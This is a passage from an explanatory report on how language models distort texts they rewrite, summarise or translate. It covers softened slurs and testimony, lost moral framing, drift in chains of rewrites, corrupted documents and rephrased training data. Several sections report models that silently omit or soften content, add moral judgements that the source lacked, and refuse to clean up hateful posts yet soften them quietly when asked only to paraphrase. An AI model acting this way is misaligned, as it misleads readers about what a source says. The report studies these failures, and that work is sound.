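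Gemini omitted these sentences rather than softening them. Omission loses more of the text, but a reader who compares the two versions can find the gap. Tekgürler points out that software which skips failed requests could hide the gaps in a long document, and that the missing sentences may be the ones a victim most needed others to read. Softening would be harder to catch, because nothing is visibly missing if a witness says "raped" and the word is translated as "mistreated". This matters beyond the individual case because, as *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025) notes, survivors' testimony affects how societies pursue justice and reconciliation after an atrocity.

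Gemini 1.5 Pro is old too, and newer models read historical documents much better. In *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), an editor of the letters of US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore was awed by how well Gemini 3 Pro reads terrible handwriting. The editor reports no softening, but Gemini misread "Vetos" as "Votes" in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), a model meant to correct scanning errors changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores".

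In both cases a more familiar word replaced an unusual one. The same could happen to an obsolete term of abuse, but neither source covers that, so it is unclear how often models replace such terms in old documents. Documentary editors would object to any such change, because their rule is to print every word as the author wrote it and to explain any unavoidable changes in the front matter.

People who build historical collections often keep offensive language on purpose. *American Stories* (2023), a collection of old US newspapers, does not filter it out, because that would ruin the collection for studying how meanings and attitudes have changed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) takes a similar view of the output of its language models, which were trained only on Polish texts from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one model continued with the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper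 who spreads drunkenness. The paper says that suppressing such output would make the models less useful to historians. It also recommends against opening them to the public without a filter and a clear explanation, which seems reasonable given how different the two audiences are.

### Moral words in news summaries

A summary can lose a text's moral judgements even if the text contains no rude words. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) gives the example of an article in which a journalist quotes environmental groups condemning a US climate plan. A summary that says "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate, but the reader can't tell how strongly they condemned it.

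The researchers used 400 news articles in which people had already marked the words for events and actions and labelled about a fifth of them as morally loaded. They set aside 60 articles for testing, with an average of 19 different moral words each, and had Llama 3 70B summarise them in up to 200 words, using five prompts. One prompt included a list of moral words picked out by a classifier, a smaller model trained on the human labels in the other 340 articles.

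Sixty-two US residents highlighted the passages they found morally framed and rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved them. Eight media researchers rated the summaries of 24 articles on a similar scale.

| Instruction to the model | Moral words kept | Readers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Preserve its moral framing | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
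| First list the moral words, then keep them | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Keep the words on the classifier's list | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Keep the words that people had marked | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

The experiment doesn't show that Llama avoids moral language, because a summary has to drop most of an article's words of every kind. The articles in the collection average about 25 sentences, so a 150-word summary is probably around a quarter of the original length. With the plain prompt, Llama dropped 13 of 19 moral words and kept 31 percent, about what one would expect if it had treated them like any other words.

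Summaries based on the classifier's list contained more moral words than the plain ones, which shows that a summary has room for more moral language. Part of the gain came from length, since the summaries based on the list averaged 174 words and the plain ones 153. But they also contained more moral words per hundred, 5.0 compared with 3.8.

The classifier's list raised readers' average rating by only a quarter of a point, but this gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The experts saw a larger improvement, though they rated fewer articles. Summaries based on the human list kept the most words, but readers rated them no higher than those based on the classifier's list.

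Quotations may explain part of the improvement. They made up 9 percent of the articles' text but contained 16 percent of the moral words. The plain summaries had about one quotation each, while the summaries based on the classifier's list had more than three. Quoting a judgement preserves its strength and shows who made it.

### Judgements that nobody made

The experts also found moral framing in the summaries that was not in the articles. One summary called some revelations "a blow for the Trump campaign". Liscio and colleagues warn that without proper guidance, models may project their own moral biases onto neutral passages.

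The data suggest that asking the model to preserve moral framing was partly why it added framing. When experts explained why they had rated two summaries differently, about 3 percent of their comments on the plain summaries concerned added framing. This rose to 14 percent when the prompt asked the model to preserve the moral framing, and to 23 percent when the model first made its own list of moral words. Better guidance did not reliably solve the problem, since the share was 2 percent with the classifier's list but 17 percent with the human one. There were only about 40 comments per prompt, so the differences between the lists may mean little.

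Models can also add emotional language when they aren't asked to preserve a text's emotion. In the essays about self-driving cars, Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' revisions raised the share of positive language by 37 to 54 percent and of negative language by 24 to 38 percent. The students' own revisions typically changed each by less than 5 percent. *CLEAR* (2025) reports a slight average move towards neutrality when Llama 3.1 improved people's arguments, but individual texts changed greatly in both directions. Of the texts it measured, 335 became clearly more negative, 211 clearly more positive and only 203 stayed about the same.

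Counting emotional words is a poor way to tell whether a text blames someone. "The brakes failed and three people died" is very negative but contains no accusation. Changing "failed" to "had not been serviced" makes the sentence sound calmer but suggests that somebody was at fault.

### When people want softer language

Many people would welcome some softening. A tenant writing to a landlord about a broken boiler may want a model to remove the insults and keep the complaint. Someone who receives abuse online may want to know what a message says without reading the slurs. Journalists' moral framing is not always worth keeping either, and Liscio and colleagues suggest showing readers a neutral summary beside one that preserves the framing.

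Researchers call the deliberate softening of offensive language detoxification. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rewrite toxic texts to remove the toxicity. They then trained one copy of a smaller model on those rewrites and another on rewrites by people. The first copy wrote more fluently, but it scored 0.70 for preserving content, against 0.85 for the second. The score measures embedding similarity, so some of the difference may come from wording alone.

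GPT-4o mini also failed at first to rewrite 4,103 of 11,905 hateful social media posts, mostly because it refused. It refused only one in 300 of the requests to paraphrase sentences from web pages, but the posts were probably worse on average, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the model may refuse to clean up a hateful message when asked to, yet do so without the user's knowledge when asked only for a paraphrase.

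Some tools that soften language keep the user informed. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a system for programmers' forums that explains to the person posting why a comment is offensive and offers milder words. The system in *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) attaches a notice that it has changed the tone. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that tones down sensational texts for consumers, and its developers measured how often the rewrite contradicted the original.

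*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for content moderators, who read hate speech all day and can suffer lasting psychological harm from it. The tool hides the target of a comment and paraphrases the offensive words, and the moderator can click to see the original of either. In a simulated moderation job with 100 comments, 80 people saw either the original comments or versions with some or all of these features.

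Moderators who saw softened comments were about as accurate as those who saw the originals. They were no less tired and in no better mood, which surprised the researchers, although many said in interviews that the tool had protected them. They also rated the hate as less severe, so a moderator choosing between a warning and a ban should probably check the original first.

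## What happens when texts are rewritten repeatedly or rewritten to train other models?

Readers at the end of a chain of rewrites usually can't click to see the original, as a moderator using HateBuffer can. For example, someone may read a scientific paper's findings only after three rewrites, when a press office has summarised the paper, a news site has simplified the summary, and a chatbot has condensed the news article.

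### Bartlett's readers

Psychologists studied such chains long before language models existed. In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in what he called serial reproduction. One person read a text, waited a while and wrote it down from memory. The next person read that version and did the same.

Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story in which a young man joins a war party and realises that his companions are ghosts. His English readers shortened the story and made it more like the stories they already knew. Canoes became boats, and the ghosts tended to drop out, although the plot depends on them. Bartlett also passed arguments and news reports along his chains. He found that names and numbers rarely survived for long, and that even in a short chain "opinions and conclusions are reversed".

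Researchers now call this design a transmission chain, because each rewrite becomes the source text for the next. If a property of the text drifts towards a particular value, they call that value an attractor. If everyone in the chain changes the text in the same direction, very different source texts can end up alike.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how angry a letter sounds, and a model always moves letters towards a score of v. Each rewrite keeps a share m of the remaining distance from v. After n rewrites, a letter that started at x₀ has the score:

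xₙ = v + mⁿ(x₀ − v)

If v is 0.2, an angry letter with a score of 0.9 starts 0.7 above the attractor. If m is 0.8, the first rewrite reduces this distance to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the new score is 0.2 + 0.56 = 0.76.

| Rewrites | Angry letter | Calm letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The calm letter becomes slightly angrier because it started below the attractor. After ten rewrites, the two letters are less than 0.09 apart, and a reader could hardly tell which writer was furious.

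A simple chain of rewrites has no original opinions pulling the text back, unlike the social-network model of edited posts. The numbers here are invented, and real models don't move every text by a fixed share.

### Telephone games with models

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) adapted Bartlett's design for six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers started with 20 human-written texts and ran each chain for 50 steps, five times per text. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

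To find the attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its first one:

final score = I + s × first score

The attractor's position is I ÷ (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. At a strength of 1, the final score doesn't depend on the source text. The line covers all 50 steps, so s corresponds to m⁵⁰ in the chain formula. A strength of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an m of about 0.986. At that value, each rewrite removes about 1.4 percent of the distance to the attractor, which is too little to notice in a single rewrite.

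Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and in most chains it fell quickly to almost zero. Positivity changed much less when the models only rephrased. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them. Attractors were stronger when the task was freer, so the rephrasing chains, which are closest to ordinary editing, showed the weakest effects.

A model's first rewrite was also a poor predictor of its later ones. When the models wrote versions inspired by a text, Mistral 7B's were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at the first step, but much more toxic after nine steps. A company that compares models on single answers could pick the wrong one for a long chain of rewrites.

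Repeated rewriting can also stop producing new sentences. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the most probable next word, it usually ended up repeating the same few sentences. Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama 3.1 8B, given the same sentence, alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". When the models chose words with some randomness, they kept producing new sentences for much longer.

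### Certainty in a chain

Unlike the previous two studies, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked how certain the text sounded. Five models paraphrased sentences from radiology reports and scientific findings up to five times in a row, and another model judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. Its judgements matched the average opinion of a group of 129 people better than those of a typical member of the group did.

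Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. The share that became less certain hardly grew, so the drift was in one direction. The drift also slowed, since the total after five would have been 67 percent if each paraphrase had raised the certainty of a fifth of the sentences that were still unaffected.

In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, and later ones added little. Belem and colleagues suggest that repeated paraphrasing has more to remove from radiologists' sentences, which contained about three times as many hedges and similar markers per hundred words, but they did not test this explanation.

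The damage can matter to a patient. In one example, a radiologist wrote that lung disease was one possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray. After a single paraphrase by Qwen3 8B, the text gave lung disease as the definite explanation.

### The lorry driver's compensation

Translation adds another source of error. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Here is what happened to a news item that Llama 3.1 8B translated through Thai:

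| Round trips | What the item reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver is fined after slabs fall off the lorry and write off a passing car worth £50,000 |
| 2 | One slab falls, and the damaged car is worth "up to £50,000" |
| 10 | A bus is fined $50,000 after a large rock falls off it |
| 50 | A bus receives $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it |
| 100 | A small car receives the compensation |

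The value of the car becomes the size of the fine, and then the fine becomes compensation. By the fiftieth round trip, the party to blame for the accident has become its victim. None of the versions looks garbled, so a reader who saw only the last one would have no reason to doubt it.

In this extreme case, translation chains through French, German or Dutch lost facts slowly, while those through Thai lost them fastest, perhaps because the models had seen less Thai in training. Chains that combined several languages did worse still. When each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German, only about 5 percent of the claims still agreed with the original after ten rounds, or 50 translations.

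In smaller tests with French, it helped to use a stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details, and a temperature close to zero, which leaves almost no randomness. With these measures, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about level. But a stable text can still contain errors, because a chain that has settled into a loop also preserves any mistakes it made earlier.

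A low temperature may not preserve hedges. Belem and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero made the models change a sentence's certainty more often, usually by increasing it. Peters and Chin-Yee, however, found fewer broad claims in summaries generated at a low temperature. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a publisher would have to test the setting on its own texts.

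### How much do the instructions matter?

Any result from a chain of models also depends on the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critical review of experiments that use groups of models to imitate human societies, re-examines another telephone game, by Liu and colleagues, in which the prompt told 15 model agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". When the reviewers repeated the experiment without those words, the meaning decayed faster. The decline was hard to distinguish statistically from the decline when the prompt asked for inaccuracy.

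The review also objects that models in such games, including those of Perez and colleagues, only paraphrase a text in front of them, whereas Bartlett's readers had to take in a story, remember it and retell it. This is a strong objection to treating these chains as evidence about people. It matters much less for automated rewriting, where a tool does have both the text and an instruction. But it does mean that the rate of drift depends on the prompt as well as the model.

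An instruction can also make errors less one-sided without preventing most of them. When Belem and colleagues asked models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty, the share of scientific sentences whose certainty changed in a single paraphrase fell from 51 to 40 percent. The models now lowered certainty about as often as they raised it. In a long chain of rewrites, such balanced errors should partly cancel out on average, but individual texts can still change.

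### Sparse errors

The chains so far repeat one simple task. DELEGATE-52, a test published by Laban and colleagues in April 2026, is closer to a long office job. In it, 19 models edited real documents of 52 kinds. In one task, a model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one list in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so a program can measure the damage without anyone writing a correct answer. Ten such round trips make 20 edits.

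| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Content intact after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

The top three models lost about 25 percent on average, compared with about 50 percent across all 19. The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT 5.4 are only 16 months apart, so models released since then may do considerably better.

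These averages fall smoothly from one edit to the next, much like the angry letter's score, but the scores of individual documents fell unevenly. Most round trips did little or no harm. A few lowered a document's score by 10 points or more, the table's threshold for a severe loss, and these accounted for about 80 percent of all the damage. The better models made such errors later and less often.

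A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Two models each edit 100 documents ten times. The first removes 2.5 percent of what remains each time. The second usually changes nothing, but each time has a 5 percent chance of ruining half of what remains. On average, both lose about 22 percent. The first model damages every document equally, so checking any one of them reveals the problem. The second leaves about 60 documents intact, while the other 40 lose at least half their content. An editor who checks two or three of these might see only intact ones and could conclude that the model is safe.

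If a model consistently makes texts calmer or more certain, an editor can learn to expect this and correct for it, but severe errors have no usual direction, so they can't be corrected the same way. The strongest models also tended to corrupt content rather than delete it, so an editor who counted the entries in a ledger wouldn't notice that some were now wrong.

DELEGATE-52 offers little direct evidence about tone or moral judgement, because its programs check things like ingredients and amounts, and its tasks reorganise documents far more than polishing would. Still, changes in meaning can also be confined to a few rewrites. An essay might become gradually milder over ten rewrites, or it might lose the word "not" in one and remain intact in the other nine.

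### Rewriting the web for training

A rewrite can also affect people who never read it if it is used to train other models. Good web text for pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, is running short, so developers now have models rephrase existing pages. *BeyondWeb* (2025) notes that companies have widely adopted this practice and traces it to WRAP, a 2024 method that made pretraining more than three times as fast.

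One project rephrased two trillion tokens of text for training models, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers' own public collection, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens. They tried many prompts and found that later models learned more from pages turned into tables, lists of questions and answers, tutorials or maths problems than from plain paraphrases. A rephrasing model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) was about as useful as one with 27 billion.

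"Useful" here means that models trained on the text did better on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and maths. Those tests would hardly detect a change in the text's attitude. Rewriting a page that argues against a new tax as neutral questions and answers about the tax could keep all the facts and might even raise the scores.

Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, took more care over faithfulness. They found that a model with an ordinary prompt tends to produce shorter, summary-like text, so they trained small models to rephrase. They rewarded rephrasings for quality, similar meaning, keeping the page's structure and not growing too long. In a sample of 30,000 texts, their method preserved about 95 percent of the key points, and it omitted up to 92 percent fewer key points than two earlier methods.

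Models trained on the resulting text also scored lower when the rewards for faithfulness were removed, so developers have a practical reason as well as an ethical one to care about faithfulness. But the reward for similar meaning was based on a form of embedding similarity, and any text above a fixed threshold received the full reward, perhaps even one that had lost a "never".

### Harmful pages with a lesson added

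Researchers sometimes change the moral framing of training data on purpose when they rewrite it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to know about terrible things without learning to imitate or endorse them. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite harmful web pages to explain the risks or the context, producing more than 100 billion tokens of new text.

One original is the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging, the third is on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about a picture of "some people hanging from trees", and a parent answers that people did "very hurtful things", often because of racism and "a lack of understanding and respect".

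In the published extract of the conversation, the parent condemns the lynchings, which the caption does not. But the extract leaves out the town, the year, the number of victims and the souvenirs, which are perhaps the most damning detail, so readers get the judgment without some of the facts that support it. The extract also wrongly refers to a tree, when the mob in Duluth used a light pole.

Rewriting harmful material for pretraining may be safer than leaving it out. A follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), compared models that saw rewritten harmful material from various points in training with one that saw only safe pages. When text was generated in the usual way, the model trained only on safe pages was the most likely to go along with harmful requests right after pretraining, apparently because a model doesn't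 learn to avoid dangers it has never read about.

### What do later models inherit?

These safety experiments show that developers can pass values on through training data when they try. In the study by Maini and colleagues, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. But besides rewriting pages, the researchers filtered the data, added examples of refusals and moral lessons, marked unsafe passages with a special tag and used the tag to steer the model's answers. We therefore can't tell from the drop how much the rewritten pages contributed on their own.

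There is also evidence that habits of language build up from one model to the next. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment with ten generations of models trained in succession. Separate lines of models converged, with the measured distance between them falling by more than half. Grammar became more regular and unusual constructions rarer, though filtering the text for quality slowed these changes. The convergence concerns word order and grammar, not opinions about abortion or war.

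Unintended changes of attitude may spread in the same way, but this is a conjecture. Yu and Xiong warn that rephrased text may carry the biases of the model that wrote it, but neither they nor Niklaus and colleagues tested the trained models' opinions. The idea is plausible because pretraining picks up regularities such as a small, consistent shift across billions of pages. However, both teams normally mixed the rephrased pages with an equal amount of original text, and later training could outweigh what a model learned from either. A direct test would be to train one model on original pages and another on rephrased versions of the same pages, then compare their opinions and how they edit other people's posts.

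### Musk's plan for Grok

In June 2025 Elon Musk wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain the model on the result.

The most visible product so far is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, which xAI launched in October 2025 with almost 900,000 articles. Some closely followed Wikipedia's articles and carried a notice saying so. It is unclear whether xAI ever carried out the second half of Musk's plan, which was to train a model on a rewritten corpus.

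Musk had a point about errors, since the web is full of them. Every developer already filters its training data, and few people would object to a model correcting a wrong date. But those who rephrase pages for training generally try to keep the pages' claims, whereas Grok was to decide which claims were wrong. Deciding that on disputed questions takes judgement, and when Grok explained posts about abortion, its judgement had depended heavily on a single guideline.

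If a similar guideline shaped a whole training corpus, the next Grok might learn the resulting slant as fact and apply it when correcting the corpus again. This is speculation, but it would be hard for outsiders to rule out. They can compare a Grokipedia article with the Wikipedia article on the same subject, but companies rarely publish their training text.

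## Why do different models push texts in the same directions?

Companies rarely publish their training text, but some developers release copies of a model from several stages of training, so outsiders can see when a habit appears. A base model has only learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then tune it, first by training it to imitate example answers and then with preference training, which rewards answers that human or automated raters score highly. If the base model already has a habit, tuning can't have started it.

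At least six causes could make competing companies' models change texts in the same directions, and several may operate at once. In the table, "intervention" means somebody changed the suspected cause and the output changed too. "Correlation" means the two occur together, and "plausibility" means only that the mechanism makes sense.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
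| Models favour common phrasing | Base models already write like an average person | Correlation |
| Preference training rewards familiar, polished and agreeable text | Raters prefer typical wording, and preference training strengthens the habit | Correlation for raters' taste, intervention for tuning as a whole |
| Safety training discourages offensive words | Tuned models soften quoted slurs and base models keep them | Mostly plausibility |
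| Human simplifications leave things out | Models that learn from them delete more | Plausibility |
| The request invites change | A differently worded request changes the direction | Intervention, with more effect on the size of changes than on their direction |
| The company that deploys the model adds instructions | One model behaves differently in different products | Intervention |

### Common phrasing

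Few other people would have chosen a writer's most unusual phrases. A model that regenerates the text word by word may therefore replace them with ordinary ones, and will seldom do the opposite.

Base models also show signs of pushing texts in the same directions. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which human news writers differed more from one another than from any of the base models. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), all 13 models, tuned and untuned, diverged in style on at least 15 of 24 features. Tuning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

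But a base model can imitate an individual style well. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of various British texts and compared their continuations with the real ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B was the best imitator. On average, its continuations differed in style from the real ones about as much as the two halves of the human texts differed from each other. The tuned version failed completely on some texts. Perhaps 500 words of unusual prose are enough to make more unusual prose the most likely continuation, at least for a model that hasn't been trained as an assistant.

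The way a model picks words seems to matter less than the probabilities it has learned. If the picking caused the drift, it should be smaller at a temperature of 1, when a model draws words in proportion to their probabilities, than at 0, when it always takes the likeliest word. Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature on style. Van Nuenen repeated the rewriting of 50 personal stories at 0, 0.7 and 1, and the pattern of changes was almost identical, with correlations above 0.96. (These correlations compare the patterns, so the changes could still have been somewhat larger at one setting.)

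### What raters prefer

Familiar wording is easy to read, and raters may mistake that ease for quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings, with each pair matched on prompt and correctness score. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful when a base model assigned it a higher probability, and the result was similar with a second base model. But equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so part of this apparent preference for typical wording may be a preference for clear writing.

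Even a mild bias can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues assume that an answer's score is its real usefulness u plus α × log p, where p is its probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training also has a setting, β, for how firmly it keeps the model close to the base model. If the training works perfectly, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to:

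p^γ × e^(u/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, only p^γ separates them. Here is an invented example, in which a model completes "The company's silence was ..." and considers just three words:

| Word | Base model | After training, γ = 3 | After training, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unacceptable | 50% | 78% | 92% |
| wrong | 30% | 17% | 7% |
| wicked | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The raters in this example only slightly prefer common words and don't object to "wicked", but with γ at 5 the model goes from using "wicked" one time in five to one time in a hundred.

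Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue almost 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" as a verb rose from 4 uses per million words in the base version to 125 in the tuned one, and "nuanced" from under 1 to 51. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

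Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants compared pairs of abstracts of about the same length, one with many of the words the tuned model overuses and one with few. After the researchers excluded careless participants, the rest chose the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

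This evidence is weaker than it looks because the main statistical test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although the same people rated many pairs. A second analysis accounts for this, and its figures imply a margin of error of about three points either way, so an even split is still plausible. Versions containing "nuanced" lost slightly more often than they won. A small preference could still matter over millions of ratings, but this experiment doesn't firmly establish one.

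### Before and after tuning

If preference training were the main cause, most of the change should appear at that stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), using Olmo 3, whose developer has published a version from every training stage. Each version answered the same prompts 16 times, and they used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's variety for two lines of training, one for a model that reasons before answering and one for an ordinary assistant.

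| Line | Example answers | Preference training | Final reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In both model lines, training on example answers reduced variety the most. The reasoning model's examples came from only two other models, while the assistant's came from a wider mix. Models that skipped both the examples and the preference training kept 93 percent of the variety. But a model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

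*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found a similar pattern in stories by two older families of small models. After the models were trained on example answers, their stories became 9 percent more predictable to an outside model in one family and 25 percent more predictable in the other. Preference training did not increase this further, although the later stories were more predictable to each family's own final model.

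The researchers also tested whether tuning makes models favor predictable writing more when they act as judges. Developers increasingly use models as raters, so such a preference could reinforce predictable writing. Tuning did not strengthen any judge's preference for the more predictable of two stories by as much as a percentage point, but with only ten writing prompts, the study can't rule out an increase of about five points.

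Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. The content of the examples probably matters more than the stage at which a developer uses them.

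We also can't predict from a loss of variety which way a model will push someone's text. Tuning can even remove a habit people associate with AI. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,000 words of essays, and the tuned version used none in about 9,000. The counts are tiny, but the newer models in van Nuenen's study added many dashes.

In the test closest to ordinary rewriting, Perez and colleagues also ran their telephone game with base and tuned versions of two models. The tuned versions moved texts towards shorter and more difficult prose, but towards about the same level of positivity as the base versions did. This test therefore gives little support to the idea that tuning makes rewrites more agreeable.

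### Offensive words

Safety training teaches a model not to produce slurs and abuse. A slur has the same tokens whether the model is quoting it or using it, so the training could discourage both unless its examples distinguish them. This would explain why GPT-4o mini softened most taboo sentences when asked only to paraphrase them.

Perez and colleagues' comparison supports this only in part. The tuned versions seemed to push texts away from toxic language more strongly, but the base versions moved texts towards nearly the same low level of toxicity. They suggest that developers may already have filtered the base models' training data. The same shift could also happen without filtering, because most writing contains no abuse, so any drift towards ordinary wording will make an abusive text milder.

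Their comparison covers all of tuning, so it can't isolate the effect of safety training. Researchers could test that effect by tuning two copies of a base model, including safety examples for only one, and having both paraphrase quotations that contain slurs.

### Learning to delete

Researchers often train simplification systems on original texts paired with simpler versions written by people. People leave things out when they simplify, as the Chinese adaptor did with the monk's promise to the demon. Training rewards a model for predicting the human version, including its omissions.

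A model can turn a tendency among editors into a rule. Suppose "probably" appears in 100 original texts and editors dropped it from 60 of them. A model that learns this pattern perfectly will assign a 60 percent probability to dropping the word. If it always chooses the most likely option, it will drop "probably" every time.

Scoring a model's outputs against human versions, as the study of English and French simplifications did, can have the same effect. If developers then train the model to reduce the differences, it will learn to cut what the human editors cut.

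This account is reasonable for specialised simplifiers, but there is no direct evidence that it explains the behaviour of general chatbots, whose developers seldom disclose how many such pairs they used. Perez and colleagues' results don't fit it well either. If human simplifications had shaped the tuned models, their texts should have become easier to read as well as shorter, but they became harder to read. However, that test involved paraphrasing, and models might change texts differently when asked to simplify them.

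### The request and the company's instructions

Van Nuenen found that asking a model to "rewrite" a text moved all 13 measures of style in the same direction as asking it to "improve" the text, and about as far. The word "improve", which implies that something is wrong with the text, therefore can't be the main cause. But "rewrite" also asks for changes, so the request could still be part of the cause.

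Abdulhai and colleagues also asked three models to correct only the grammar of essays, which is closer to asking for no change. When the models weren't given an expert's comments, two of them moved the essays much less. The wording of a request therefore seems to affect how far a text moves more than the direction it moves in. Certainty is a partial exception, since models told to preserve it lowered it about as often as they raised it.

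How much a model changes a text also depends on the source. In van Nuenen's study, the models removed many contractions from transcripts of speech (a drop of 1.15 standard deviations), fewer from Reddit posts (0.53) and very few from written recollections (0.11). This is consistent with the models pulling every text towards the same moderately formal style, since the recollections were already close to it.

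Changing the prompt can also bring back some of the variety that tuning hides. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several poems, stories or jokes at once, with a probability for each, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they asked for one at a time. The tuned models could evidently still produce less typical answers. This helps someone who wants ideas, but not a writer who wants back a phrase that the model removed.

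The company that deploys a model usually adds instructions that users don't see. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short instruction and with the long one that ChatGPT used in November 2023. With the long instruction, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short one. Similarly, the slant in Grok's explanations depended on a single guideline.

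Hidden instructions can't easily explain why competing models make similar changes. Van Nuenen used three models through the companies' programming interfaces, which normally bypass the instructions written for their chat apps, and the models still changed the stories in the same directions.

### Agreement without a shared plan

Companies can train similar models without copying or consulting one another. As Milička and colleagues note, much of the training data comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and other easily available sources. Two models that learn to predict the same pages will arrive at similar probabilities. If "passed away" is more common than "croaked" in letters of condolence on the web, both models will learn to assign it a higher probability in such letters, even if neither company set out to teach that preference.

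The same could happen with contested topics. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases across families of models and suggest overlapping internet data as a possible reason. But shared opinions on the web can't fully explain the similarity, since a model's stated opinions correlated with its editing bias at only 0.41.

Raters can also push different models in the same direction. Two companies may hire entirely different raters, but if most people find familiar wording easier to read, both groups will rate it higher.

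Developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models. The example answers for Olmo 3 came partly from Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and several of OpenAI's GPT models, so Olmo could have picked up habits from any of them. A fairly small set of examples may be enough to pass on a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's tuning data. Other developers' models may well repeat the pattern if they are trained on that model's fiction.

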